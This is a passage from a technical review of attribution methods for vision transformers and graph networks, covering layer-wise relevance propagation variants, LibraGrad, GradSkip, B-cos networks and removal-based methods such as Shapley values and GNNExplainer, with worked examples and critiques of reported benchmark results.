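A stable heat map can still ignore most of what the model computed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, requires the explanation to account for the whole output. LRP treats the score of one class as a fixed amount of relevance and passes it back through the network until every patch or node has a share. The shares must add up to the score, a requirement called conservation. A share can be negative if that part of the input counts against the class.

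### One layer at a time

Take a layer that computes $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ for the input (1, 3). The output is 5, of which $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes 3. If $y$ is the class score, these contributions are the relevance of the two inputs. If $y$ is a value in the middle of the network and has received a relevance of 10 from later layers, LRP keeps the proportions and passes on 4 and 6. For a layer with several outputs,

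$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$ and $R_i$ that of input $i$. The fractions for each output add up to 1, so the total stays the same. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

Constant terms make it harder to propagate the output back without loss. If a layer computes $2x_1 + x_2 + 1$ and outputs 6, 1 of that 6 belongs to neither input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts the relevance of such bias terms as preserved, although that relevance never reaches the image.

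Contributions that cancel are a bigger problem. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the output is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it from reaching zero. The γ-rule also increases every positive weight by a fraction γ before it computes the shares. With positive inputs and γ = 0.25, the contributions become 12.5 and −9.9, and the relevance is split into 4.8 and −3.8, which still add up to 1.

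### Products and divisions in transformers

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs (which replace negative numbers with zero), multiplying each input and each bias by its ordinary gradient gives contributions that add up to the output. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves this and shows which parts of a transformer break this property.

Computing relevance as a value times its gradient overcounts when two values are multiplied together. Attention multiplies a weight $a$ by a value $v$, and both depend on the image. If $a = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, the output is 2. The gradient for $a$ is 4, so its relevance is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The gradient for $v$ is 0.5, so its relevance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Their total relevance is 4, twice the output. Splitting the output evenly, with 1 for each factor, restores the correct total. Treating $a$ as a constant also restores it, by assigning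 all 2 to $v$.

Division has the opposite effect. LayerNorm, the rescaling step in every transformer layer, subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Because scaling the input doesn't change the output, the gradient along the input is zero, and the entries of gradient times input sum to zero. The individual entries can still be large, so the resulting map may look normal.

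### AttnLRP and constant attention weights

AttnLRP gives each of these operations its own rule. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) presented an earlier method, CP-LRP, which avoids most of the difficulty by treating the attention weights as constants.

| Operation | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | Half to each factor | Everything to the value |
| Softmax from scores $x$ to weights $s$ | $R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\big)$ | Receives no relevance |
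| LayerNorm | Divisor constant, relevance unchanged | The same |

For a whole attention head with output $O = AV$, the AttnLRP rule for products is

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

with a small ε in the denominators. The relevance of $A$ then passes through the softmax to the queries and keys.

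The softmax rule passes back only part of the relevance it receives. For scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second gets nothing. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.73 to a hidden bias, because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its scores are zero. Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, but this could assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step divides by that score. In a language model, the relevance values grew to around $10^{15}$, and the maps looked like random noise.

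The rule's output also changes when the same constant is added to every score, which makes no difference to the network. Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same weights as 1 and 0, but the rule now gives 0.54 and −0.27, which still add up to 0.27.

Achtibat and colleagues tested methods on ViT-Base by removing parts of ImageNet images, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19, compared with 1.31 for rollout and 2.53 for CP-LRP with the ε-rule. But CP-LRP with the γ-rule scored 6.06, so nearly all of the improvement on ViTs came from the γ-rule, which reduces noise in the linear layers, and very little came from AttnLRP's new rules for attention.

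Passing relevance through the softmax can even make relevance scores less faithful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the relevance of each word in a film review with how much removing that word changed a language model's output. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, which does not pass relevance through the softmax, and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which does. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. The paper suggests that the softmax rule fails when many scores are similar, because it extrapolates from very small changes, and removing a word is a large change.

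These maps can reveal possible shortcuts. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP, with attention weights held constant, to a ViT that recognises individual gorillas. When a classifier on the ViT's internal vectors labelled a gorilla as female, some relevance fell on the infant she was nursing.

### Four operations for many architectures

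AttnLRP covers the original ViT, but many newer models mix patches differently. Swin shifts its attention windows between layers and merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a division and a product that takes less computation.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, avoid deriving new rules for every architecture. They break attention and patch merging down into four types of operation:

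| Type | Examples | HiLRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Queries, keys, values, pooling, patch merging | Shares in proportion to contributions, with the γ-rule |
| Product of two computed values | Attention weights times values | One factor constant, everything to the other |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, LayerNorm, the divisor in linear attention | Divisor or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Window shifts, reshaping, joining vectors | Relevance moves with its value |

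Patch merging, for example, is a reindexing step followed by a linear map: it joins the vectors of four patches end to end, then multiplies the result by one matrix. If HiLRP counted only positive contributions, and those of the four patches were 3, 1, 1 and 0, it would split a relevance of 10 into 6, 2, 2 and 0. In practice it uses the γ-rule with γ = 0.25, which also gives negative contributions some influence.

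The conservation proof is short. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $j$ to output $i$, and $z_i$ the sum of these contributions. Adding up the relevance of all inputs and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_j R(a_j) = \sum_j\sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\,R(y_i) = \sum_i R(y_i)\,\frac{\sum_j z_{ij}}{z_i} = \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Reindexing moves relevance without changing its total, and treating a factor or divisor as a constant makes the other two types of step linear. If every step preserves the total, the whole sequence does too. The exceptions are biases and the small ε in the denominators, which absorb some relevance.

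Nishankar and colleagues also tried AttnLRP on these models without adding rules for the new operations. Where a rule is missing, the software uses ordinary gradients, and a single normalisation layer without a rule reduces the total relevance to zero. The table shows the total relevance at the input as a fraction of the class score, and the pointing score, which is the share of 100 images in which the highest-scored pixel lay on the object.

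| Model | AttnLRP, total | AttnLRP, pointing | HiLRP, total | HiLRP, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The AttnLRP maps locate the object well even when their values sum to zero, because such a map still has a highest point. A pointing test therefore can't detect this failure. HiLRP's software includes a check that stops the run if a normalisation layer isn't using its assigned propagation rule.

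However, HiLRP's own relevance totals are well below 1. Nishankar and colleagues verified conservation to within $10^{-11}$ for individual operations in a high-precision test implementation, but on EfficientViT-B1 only 13% of the class score reaches the pixels. They attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers, but by their formula that rule conserves relevance for any γ, so biases may explain part of the loss. They also dismiss AttnLRP's softmax rule as a heuristic because it kept only 29% of the relevance in their ablation, compared with 82% for constant attention weights. HiLRP's maps for EfficientViT-B1 and MaxViT are also heuristics by that standard.

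The full comparison covers 14 other methods and 10 architectures, two of them convolutional networks on which HiLRP was not run. On the eight transformer models, HiLRP has the highest average pointing score, 0.91, followed by AttnLRP with 0.88. HiLRP's scores range from 0.70 on the original ViT-Base to 0.98. Scores for LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking parts of the image, vary less, staying between 0.80 and 0.90. These results contradict two claims by Nishankar and colleagues, that HiLRP has the smallest spread and that its worst model is MobileViT-v2.

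HiLRP's clearest advantage is on linear attention. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses it, Grad-CAM's pointing score dropped to 0.55, compared with 0.97 for HiLRP. A second test compared the maps with Shapley values, which measure a region's average effect on the score when regions are added in many different orders. The rank correlation on EfficientViT-B2 was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin and PVT, the differences between the two methods were within the noise. Nishankar and colleagues chose these tests because they found a common removal-based metric uninformative on such models.

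The method has several limits:

- MobileViT-v2 normalises over the whole image at once, which none of the four rules handles well. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence of patches without attention, would need a fifth rule.
- The theory doesn't determine γ, although γ affects where the map peaks on every model. On EfficientViT-B2 it also affects the total, which grows sharply as γ approaches zero.
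- The test images mostly show one large object in the centre. A fixed bright spot in the middle, which ignores the image, beat every method on two of the localisation measures.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the same idea at a lower level, that of elementary operations. Its method, DynamicLRP, follows the record of these operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. It propagates relevance through each operation in reverse order, usually once all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

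### LibraGrad: repairing the gradient

Mehri and colleagues reach similar rules by starting with the ordinary gradient and changing it only where it double-counts or vanishes. Their method, LibraGrad, treats attention weights, LayerNorm's divisor, and the gates inside activation functions as constants during the backward pass. Where two branches of a network multiply each other, it halves the gradient of each. These changes don't alter the network's predictions or add computation.

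With these changes, the contributions of the inputs and biases again sum to the output. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the output and this sum on 100 images and seven architectures. The average gap was 0.0 for the repaired gradient, 11.0 for the ordinary gradient and 13.6 for AttnLRP.

The repair also improved the ranking of patches. In a test that deletes the most important patches first (higher is better), the average score of gradient times input rose from 30.7 to 45.1, about the same as AttnLRP's 44.9. Random rankings scored 25.4. A repaired version of FullGrad+, which adds up the maps from all the layers, scored highest at 64.2.

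This result is little evidence for conservation itself, because FullGrad+ counts the output once for every layer, so its total does not match the score. An ablation on EVA2, another vision transformer, also gives conservation little support. Leaving out the biases breaks conservation but lowered the deletion score only from 71.7 to 71.5, while leaving out the LayerNorm repair lowered it to 49.9. Repairing the gradient seems to matter because it corrects how much each layer counts, and an exact total is mostly a by-product.

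CP-LRP and LibraGrad handle attention and LayerNorm the same way, but CP-LRP scored only 39.8 in the deletion test. The implementation may be one reason, since *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of CP-LRP had no rule for the activation functions in the MLPs.

### GradSkip: dividing relevance between attention and the skip path

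Rollout divides each layer evenly between attention and the residual connection, or skip path. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, replace this fixed split with one that depends on the image. Their method, GradSkip, works in four steps:

1. Run the network once forwards and once backwards, and rescale the gradients so that every layer's gradient has the same overall size.
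2. Give each patch in the last layer a starting relevance based on the size of its vector and gradient, so that all patches together have a relevance of 1.
3. Weight the attention heads. A head counts for more if it attends to patches with large gradients and if it concentrates its attention on few of them.
4. Move the relevance back one layer at a time with

$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l\,(\tilde W^l)^\top R^l + (1-\beta^l)\,R^l, \qquad \beta^l = \frac{\sum|\nabla O^l \cdot O^l|}{\sum|\nabla O^l \cdot O^l| + \sum|\nabla O^l \cdot O^{l-1}|}$$

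Here $\tilde W^l$ is the weighted attention matrix, whose rows add up to 1, and $O^l$ holds the patch vectors after layer $l$. The sums run over all patches and entries.

GradSkip conserves a total of 1 rather than the class score. Its starting values are all positive, so it can't show evidence against a class.

Because $O^l$ already includes the copied input, a layer that changes nothing has $O^l = O^{l-1}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the same even split that rollout uses. The formula therefore doesn't quite match the description by Buratti and colleagues, who write that a layer which mostly copies its input sends most of its relevance through the skip path.

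On ViT-Base, GradSkip scored 0.45 on a combined insertion and deletion test that used 5,000 ImageNet images and replaced removed pixels with the mean colour. AttnLRP and Chefer's method both scored 0.29. MUTEX came closest at 0.43 but needed 14 times as much computation as GradSkip. GradSkip's lead over MUTEX depends on its settings, which Buratti and colleagues tuned with the same metric on ImageNet validation images. Raising the threshold for ignoring weak heads from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers GradSkip's score to 0.38.

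The comparison with AttnLRP also needs some caution, because AttnLRP's pointing score on ViT-Base is 0.48 in this paper but 0.78 in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. The images differ, but the choice of γ may matter more, since Achtibat and colleagues call it crucial for ViTs. GradSkip also ignores the class token, which is a serious omission for a standard ViT because the classifier uses only that token from the last layer.

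### Walks through a graph

LRP works on graph networks too, but adding up the relevance at each node hides the route the information took. GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2020, assigns relevance to walks instead. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer from input to output, and it can stay at the same node or return to an earlier one.

Suppose three nodes form a chain A–B–C with the values 1, 2 and 3. A two-layer GIN, without learned weights or nonlinear functions, adds up each node and its neighbours. After the first layer, A has the value 1 + 2 = 3 and B has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. After the second, A has 3 + 6 = 9, which is the output to explain. GNN-LRP multiplies the shares along each walk. For the walk from C through B to A,

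$$R_{C\to B\to A} = \frac{3}{6}\cdot\frac{6}{9}\cdot 9 = 3$$

because C supplies 3 of B's 6, and B supplies 6 of A's 9. The five possible walks are:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → A → A | 1 |
| B → A → A | 2 |
| A → B → A | 1 |
| B → B → A | 2 |
| C → B → A | 3 |

The relevances of the walks add up to 9. Ordinary LRP would give only the totals by starting node, which are 2 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The walks show that everything from C arrives through B. The four walks that use the edge between A and B have a total relevance of 8, and deleting that edge would lower the output by the same amount, from 9 to 1. The match is exact only because this network is linear and uses plain sums.

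Real networks store a vector at each node, so GNN-LRP multiplies matrices of shares along each walk. In a GAT, attention weights multiply the messages, so the problem of products returns. If the weights are treated as constants, the relevance of a walk contains the same product of attention weights that GATT uses, but also depends on the messages.

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a three-layer network, a molecule of 30 atoms with two bonds each has 30 × 3³ = 810 walks, since each step can also stay in place. If every node has 50 neighbours, there are 51³, or 132,651, walks to a single node. A single backward pass can compute the total relevance of the walks that stay inside a given subgraph, without listing them, by setting the relevance of all other nodes to zero at every layer.

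### Many splits with the same total

Conservation is a useful check, because a map whose total is zero or three times the class score can't be a division of that score. It also puts relevance in the same units as the class score, so if a patch has a relevance of 2 and the class score is 5, the method attributes two fifths of the score to that patch.

But conservation doesn't determine how much of the score each patch gets. A map that gives each of 196 patches 1/196 of the score conserves it perfectly but contains no information about the model. Any other map whose total isn't zero can be rescaled to conserve the score too. For a product of two values, Mehri and colleagues prove that any two shares that add up to 1 give the correct total, so a split of 90% and 10% would work as well as an even one.

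Some of the total relevance may also belong to a ViT's position embeddings, which contribute to the score along with the patches. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore this contribution and therefore violate conservation. The class score can also mislead, because a patch that raises the scores of all classes equally can get a large relevance even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

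Two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. You et al. give the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, half of the 24 goes to $x_3$ and the other half is split evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, they get 12, 6 and 6. You et al. found the same effect in a small network with linear attention, where two orders of multiplication gave AttnLRP maps with a correlation of only 0.79.

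Setting any one of the three inputs to zero lowers the output by 24. The three effects add up to 72, so no explanation can match all of them and also conserve the output.

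## Networks built so that their output splits exactly (B-cos)

Relevance propagation needs special rules for the operations in a trained network that would otherwise break conservation. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) instead replaces the network's linear units with B-cos transforms, so that every output is exactly a sum of contributions from the inputs. This requires training a new network.

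### The B-cos transform

An ordinary linear unit multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight vector $w$. The result depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them:

$$w^\top x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,\cos(x, w)$$

The B-cos transform rescales the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top x$$

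With $B = 1$, a B-cos unit is linear. Most B-cos networks use $B = 2$. For the weight (1, 0) and the input (3, 4), a linear unit outputs 3. The input has length 5, so the cosine between the weight and the input is 3/5 = 0.6, and a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and equals it only when the input points in the same direction as the weight. The training loss favours large scores for the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A larger $B$ strengthens this effect.

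### One matrix for the whole network

For a given input, the power of the cosine is just a number. A layer of B-cos units therefore multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $\tilde W(a)$, whose rows are the weight vectors, each scaled by its own factor. Stacking $L$ layers multiplies $L$ such matrices:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

where $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$. The score of class $c$ is then $\sum_i W(x)_{ci}\,x_i$, and each term of this sum is the contribution of one input.

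Suppose the first layer has two units with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $B = 2$. For the input (3, 4), the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the layer outputs 1.8 and 3.2. A single unit in the second layer has the weight (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine is 0.991 and its output is 3.61. The combined matrix has one row,

$$0.991 \times (0.6 \times 0.6,\; 0.8 \times 0.8) = (0.357,\; 0.635)$$

and multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to 3.61. In practice, one backward pass that holds all the scaling factors constant yields the row for any class.

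B-cos networks have no bias terms, because a bias would add something to the output that belongs to no input. An input of zero can't contribute to the output, so B-cos networks for images receive each colour value $r$ twice, as $r$ and as $1 - r$, which lets black pixels contribute.

For each input, a ReLU network without biases is also equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but that matrix usually looks like noise. B-cos training makes the matrix resemble the object. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 made the maps better at locating the right object but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

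The maps can still look wrong when the network does something odd. Some of the networks used the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones, and the maps correctly highlighted the edges. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets rather than the explanation method.

### Changes to a vision transformer

Böhle and colleagues converted the parts of a ViT as follows:

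- **Patch embedding.** A B-cos layer replaces the linear map that turns a patch into a vector. A second version, ViT-C, puts four convolutional layers there.
- **Attention.** For a given image, the attention matrix is a fixed set of numbers, so attention already multiplies the patch vectors by a matrix. Only the final projection that combines the heads becomes a B-cos layer. Queries, keys and values stay linear because that worked best.
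- **Normalisation.** The divisor becomes part of the input-dependent matrix, and the learned constant disappears.
- **MLPs.** B-cos layers replace the linear ones.

As in CP-LRP, a patch gets no credit for its influence on the attention weights. The patch contributions also leave out the part of the output that is attributed to the position embeddings, as in LRP. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this omission but found that it didn't harm the maps.

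Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts networks that are already trained into B-cos networks. It sets $B$ to 2 and all biases to zero in one step, then continues training. The table shows, in percent, the ImageNet accuracy of both kinds of network and the localisation score of those trained from scratch.

| Model | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | B-cos by conversion | Localisation |
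|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| ViT-C-Tiny | 72.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 86.8 |
| ViT-C-Small | 75.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 87.4 |
| ViT-C-Base | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| ViT-C-Large | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.3 |

When trained from scratch, the small B-cos models lose a lot of accuracy and the large ones lose almost none. Conversion removes most of the loss in the small models. These are modest networks trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data), so the table doesn't establish how much accuracy a stronger ViT would lose with B-cos.

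The localisation test joins four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measures how much of the positive contribution to a class falls on the image of that class. Rollout scores 25% because its map is the same for every class. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scores 55% on the B-cos ViT-Base and 42% on the ordinary one, while the B-cos map scores 75%. The convolutional layers of ViT-C add another 12 points. Böhle and colleagues suggest that these layers stop the first attention layers from mixing patches that look alike but are unrelated.

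The test somewhat overstates how well the maps locate a class. Böhle and colleagues chose images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. They also ran each ViT on nine overlapping windows of the grid, because the whole grid would be too unlike the ViT's training images. Four of those windows contain exactly one image, which makes locating the class easier for any map that follows the class score.

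Later work has added little on ViTs. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) reports that convolutions that skip pixels left artefacts in the maps, and that smoothing layers removed them. It does not show whether such layers would help a ViT.

### B-cos graph networks

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) applied the same idea to GIN in *B-cos GNNs*. GIN suits it because summing over neighbours is already linear. They replaced the MLP that updates each node with a stack of B-cos layers and fixed $\epsilon$ at 0. GIN passes on neighbours' vectors unchanged, so there was no message function to replace. After the last layer, another B-cos stack turns each node's vector into class scores, which the network sums over the nodes.

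We can prove layer by layer that the output still splits. If every node's vector is a matrix times the original features, then so is a sum of these vectors, and a B-cos layer only multiplies that sum by another matrix. One forward pass gives the prediction, and one backward pass gives the contribution of every feature of every node. A node's score is the sum of its features' contributions.

Groß and colleagues limit the method to sums and leave averaging and attention for later work. The algebra doesn't seem to require this limit, since the same argument works for a ViT's attention. Whether the weights would still align with the inputs remains an open question.

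For molecules with different types of bonds, the network adds a vector $e$ for the bond to the neighbour's vector. The paper describes this as a linear step that preserves the exact split. But adding $e$ creates the same gap as position embeddings in a ViT, because $W(x + e) = Wx + We$ and the node contributions leave out $We$.

The explanations were tested on three datasets with known answers. BA-2Motif consists of random graphs with a five-node house or ring attached. Di-Halo-Benzene contains molecules with a benzene ring that carries two halogen atoms. MNIST-75sp contains handwritten digits cut into small regions, and the answer is every region that isn't black. The score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the answer divided by the number in either. If an explanation picks five nodes and four of them belong to a five-node answer, the score is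 4/6, or 0.67.

| Method | BA-2Motif | Di-Halo-Benzene | MNIST-75sp | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 291–327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 61–78 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4–0.7 |
| B-cos GIN | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.6–1.2 |

GNNExplainer searches for a mask over the edges of each graph, and GSAT is a self-explaining GNN. B-cos leads by a wide margin, but Groß and colleagues point out that these scores measure plausibility. They hold that B-cos is faithful by construction, and they ran no removal test.

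The comparison also changes the explanation method and the network together. GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients explained an ordinary GIN, which may have relied on different nodes from the B-cos GIN. Running Integrated Gradients on the B-cos GIN, as Böhle and colleagues did for images, would have separated the effects of the method and the network. On MNIST-75sp, ranking the regions by brightness would score a perfect 1 without any network.

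On the synthetic datasets, explanation quality rose steadily as $B$ increased from 1 to 3, although the output splits exactly at every value of $B$. The improvement must therefore come from alignment rather than exactness, so the high scores may also come from alignment.

The B-cos GIN was less accurate than the ordinary GIN on real molecules. Its F1 score was 0.72 compared with 0.80 on NCI1, which records activity against lung cancer cells, and 0.73 compared with 0.79 on MolHIV, which records inhibition of HIV. GSAT scored only 2 points below the ordinary GIN on NCI1, although Groß and colleagues write that B-cos and GSAT trail by similar margins. On MNIST-75sp, the B-cos GIN was the most accurate of the three, with 0.93.

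### A contribution of zero that changes the output

Each contribution is calculated with every scaling factor fixed at its value for the given input, but removing part of the input changes those factors, just as it changes attention weights.

The earlier unit with weight (1, 0) and $B = 2$ shows the difference. Suppose a node has the features (3, 0) and its only neighbour has (0, 4). GIN adds them to get (3, 4), and the unit outputs 1.8. The matrix for this input is (0.6, 0), so the node contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the neighbour contributes 0 × 4 = 0. Deleting the neighbour changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The neighbour was therefore reducing the output by 40%, even though the exact split assigns it a contribution of 0.

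Other exact splits of the same output exist:

| Method | Node | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Drop in output after removal | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The ordinary gradient and the Shapley value both give the neighbour a negative contribution, and under each method the contributions add up to 1.8. The B-cos split differs because it ignores how the neighbour affects the cosine. As with the product of three inputs, no exact split can match the removal effects.

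In real networks too, there is a large gap between a patch's total in the heat map and the effect of deleting that patch. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) trained each network further on images with a missing patch, so that it would be used to deletions. They then divided ImageNet images into 16 patches, deleted one at a time, and correlated the drop in the class score with the patch's total in the heat map. The rank correlation was 0.31 for a B-cos version of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.26 for the best post-hoc explanation method on the ordinary ResNet-50.

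BagNet, a network that scores small regions of the image separately and averages the results, reached 0.80. Its output also splits exactly, but deleting one region leaves the scores of distant regions unchanged. Contributions predict the effect of removal when the parts don't interact. The tradeoff is lower accuracy, 64% for BagNet against 76% for the B-cos network. The study did not include a B-cos ViT.

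B-cos did better in a removal test on text. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT to a B-cos model and masked between 10% and 90% of the words in film reviews, starting with the highest-scored. The probability of the predicted class fell by 75 points on average. The best post-hoc method achieved a drop of 58 points on ordinary BERT and 70 on the B-cos version. When they kept only the highest-scored words, the probability rose by 3 points. That fits the example, where deleting an input with no contribution raised the output, although masking a word is not the same as setting an input to zero.

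Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. For sufficiently rich classes of models, linear methods whose scores add up to the output, such as Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem may not cover B-cos maps, because they depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. But their practical advice still applies, which is to find out what happens without a certain part by running the model without it.

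### Retraining against explaining afterwards

B-cos needs no separate explainer, so users don't have to optimise masks or choose propagation rules. Explaining a graph takes about a millisecond. This speed matters for a service that explains millions of predictions, but less for a study of a few hundred molecules. GNNExplainer would explain all 900 test molecules of Di-Halo-Benzene in about five minutes, much less time than it takes to train a new network.

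Conversion reduces the amount of retraining needed, though not always by much. Arya and colleagues' converted ViT-Small took 10 epochs to match the accuracy of a B-cos ViT-Small trained from scratch for 90, but ViT-Base took 57 epochs and ViT-Large took 66. The two largest ViT-C models never matched the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch. As with FGAI, the maps explain the retrained network, not the original.

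B-cos looks worthwhile for a new image classifier of moderate size or larger, because accuracy hardly drops and the maps separate classes far better than rollout does. For molecules, losing 6 to 8 points is a large sacrifice for an exact split that doesn't predict what happens when an atom is removed.

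## Explanations found by removing parts of the input

Instead of splitting the output, several methods build their explanations entirely from runs of the network with parts of the input removed.

### Single removals and the Shapley value

The simplest method removes each edge by itself and uses the drop in the output as the edge's score. It fails when edges can replace each other. Suppose a graph has three edges, a, b and c, and a network outputs 1 if a or b is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any single edge leaves the output at 1, so all three edges score 0, although the prediction depends entirely on a and b.

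The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's profit among its members, avoids this by considering every combination. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, part $i$ scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the output when part $i$ is added, over all orders in which the parts can be added. Edge a raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added before b, which happens in half of the orders. The scores are therefore 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c.

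*QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) lists four conditions that only this formula meets. The scores add up to the output for the full input (if the empty input gives 0), parts with the same effect get the same score, a part that never changes the output gets 0, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores.

But the scores don't show how the parts work together. If the network needed both a and b, the Shapley values would again be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while removing one edge at a time would give 1, 1 and 0.

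Computing exact Shapley values also requires the model's output for all $2^n$ combinations of the $n$ input parts. This takes about a billion runs for a molecule of 30 atoms and about $10^{59}$ for an image of 196 patches. Jena and colleagues propose a quantum routine that reaches an error of $\epsilon$ with about $1/\epsilon$ queries, where random sampling needs about $1/\epsilon^2$. However, their algorithm first runs the GNN on every subset of nodes, so it still takes exponentially many runs. Practical methods either estimate the values or search for one good subgraph.

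### GNNExplainer: a mask that preserves the prediction

*GNNExplainer* (2019) frames the search in terms of mutual information, which measures how much a subgraph $G_S$ reveals about the predicted class $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. As *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out, the first term is constant for a trained network, so the task is to minimise the second. A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge by it, and adjusts all the numbers by gradient descent. With the two usual penalties, the loss is

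$$-\log f(G_m) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e \big(-m_e\log m_e - (1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big)$$

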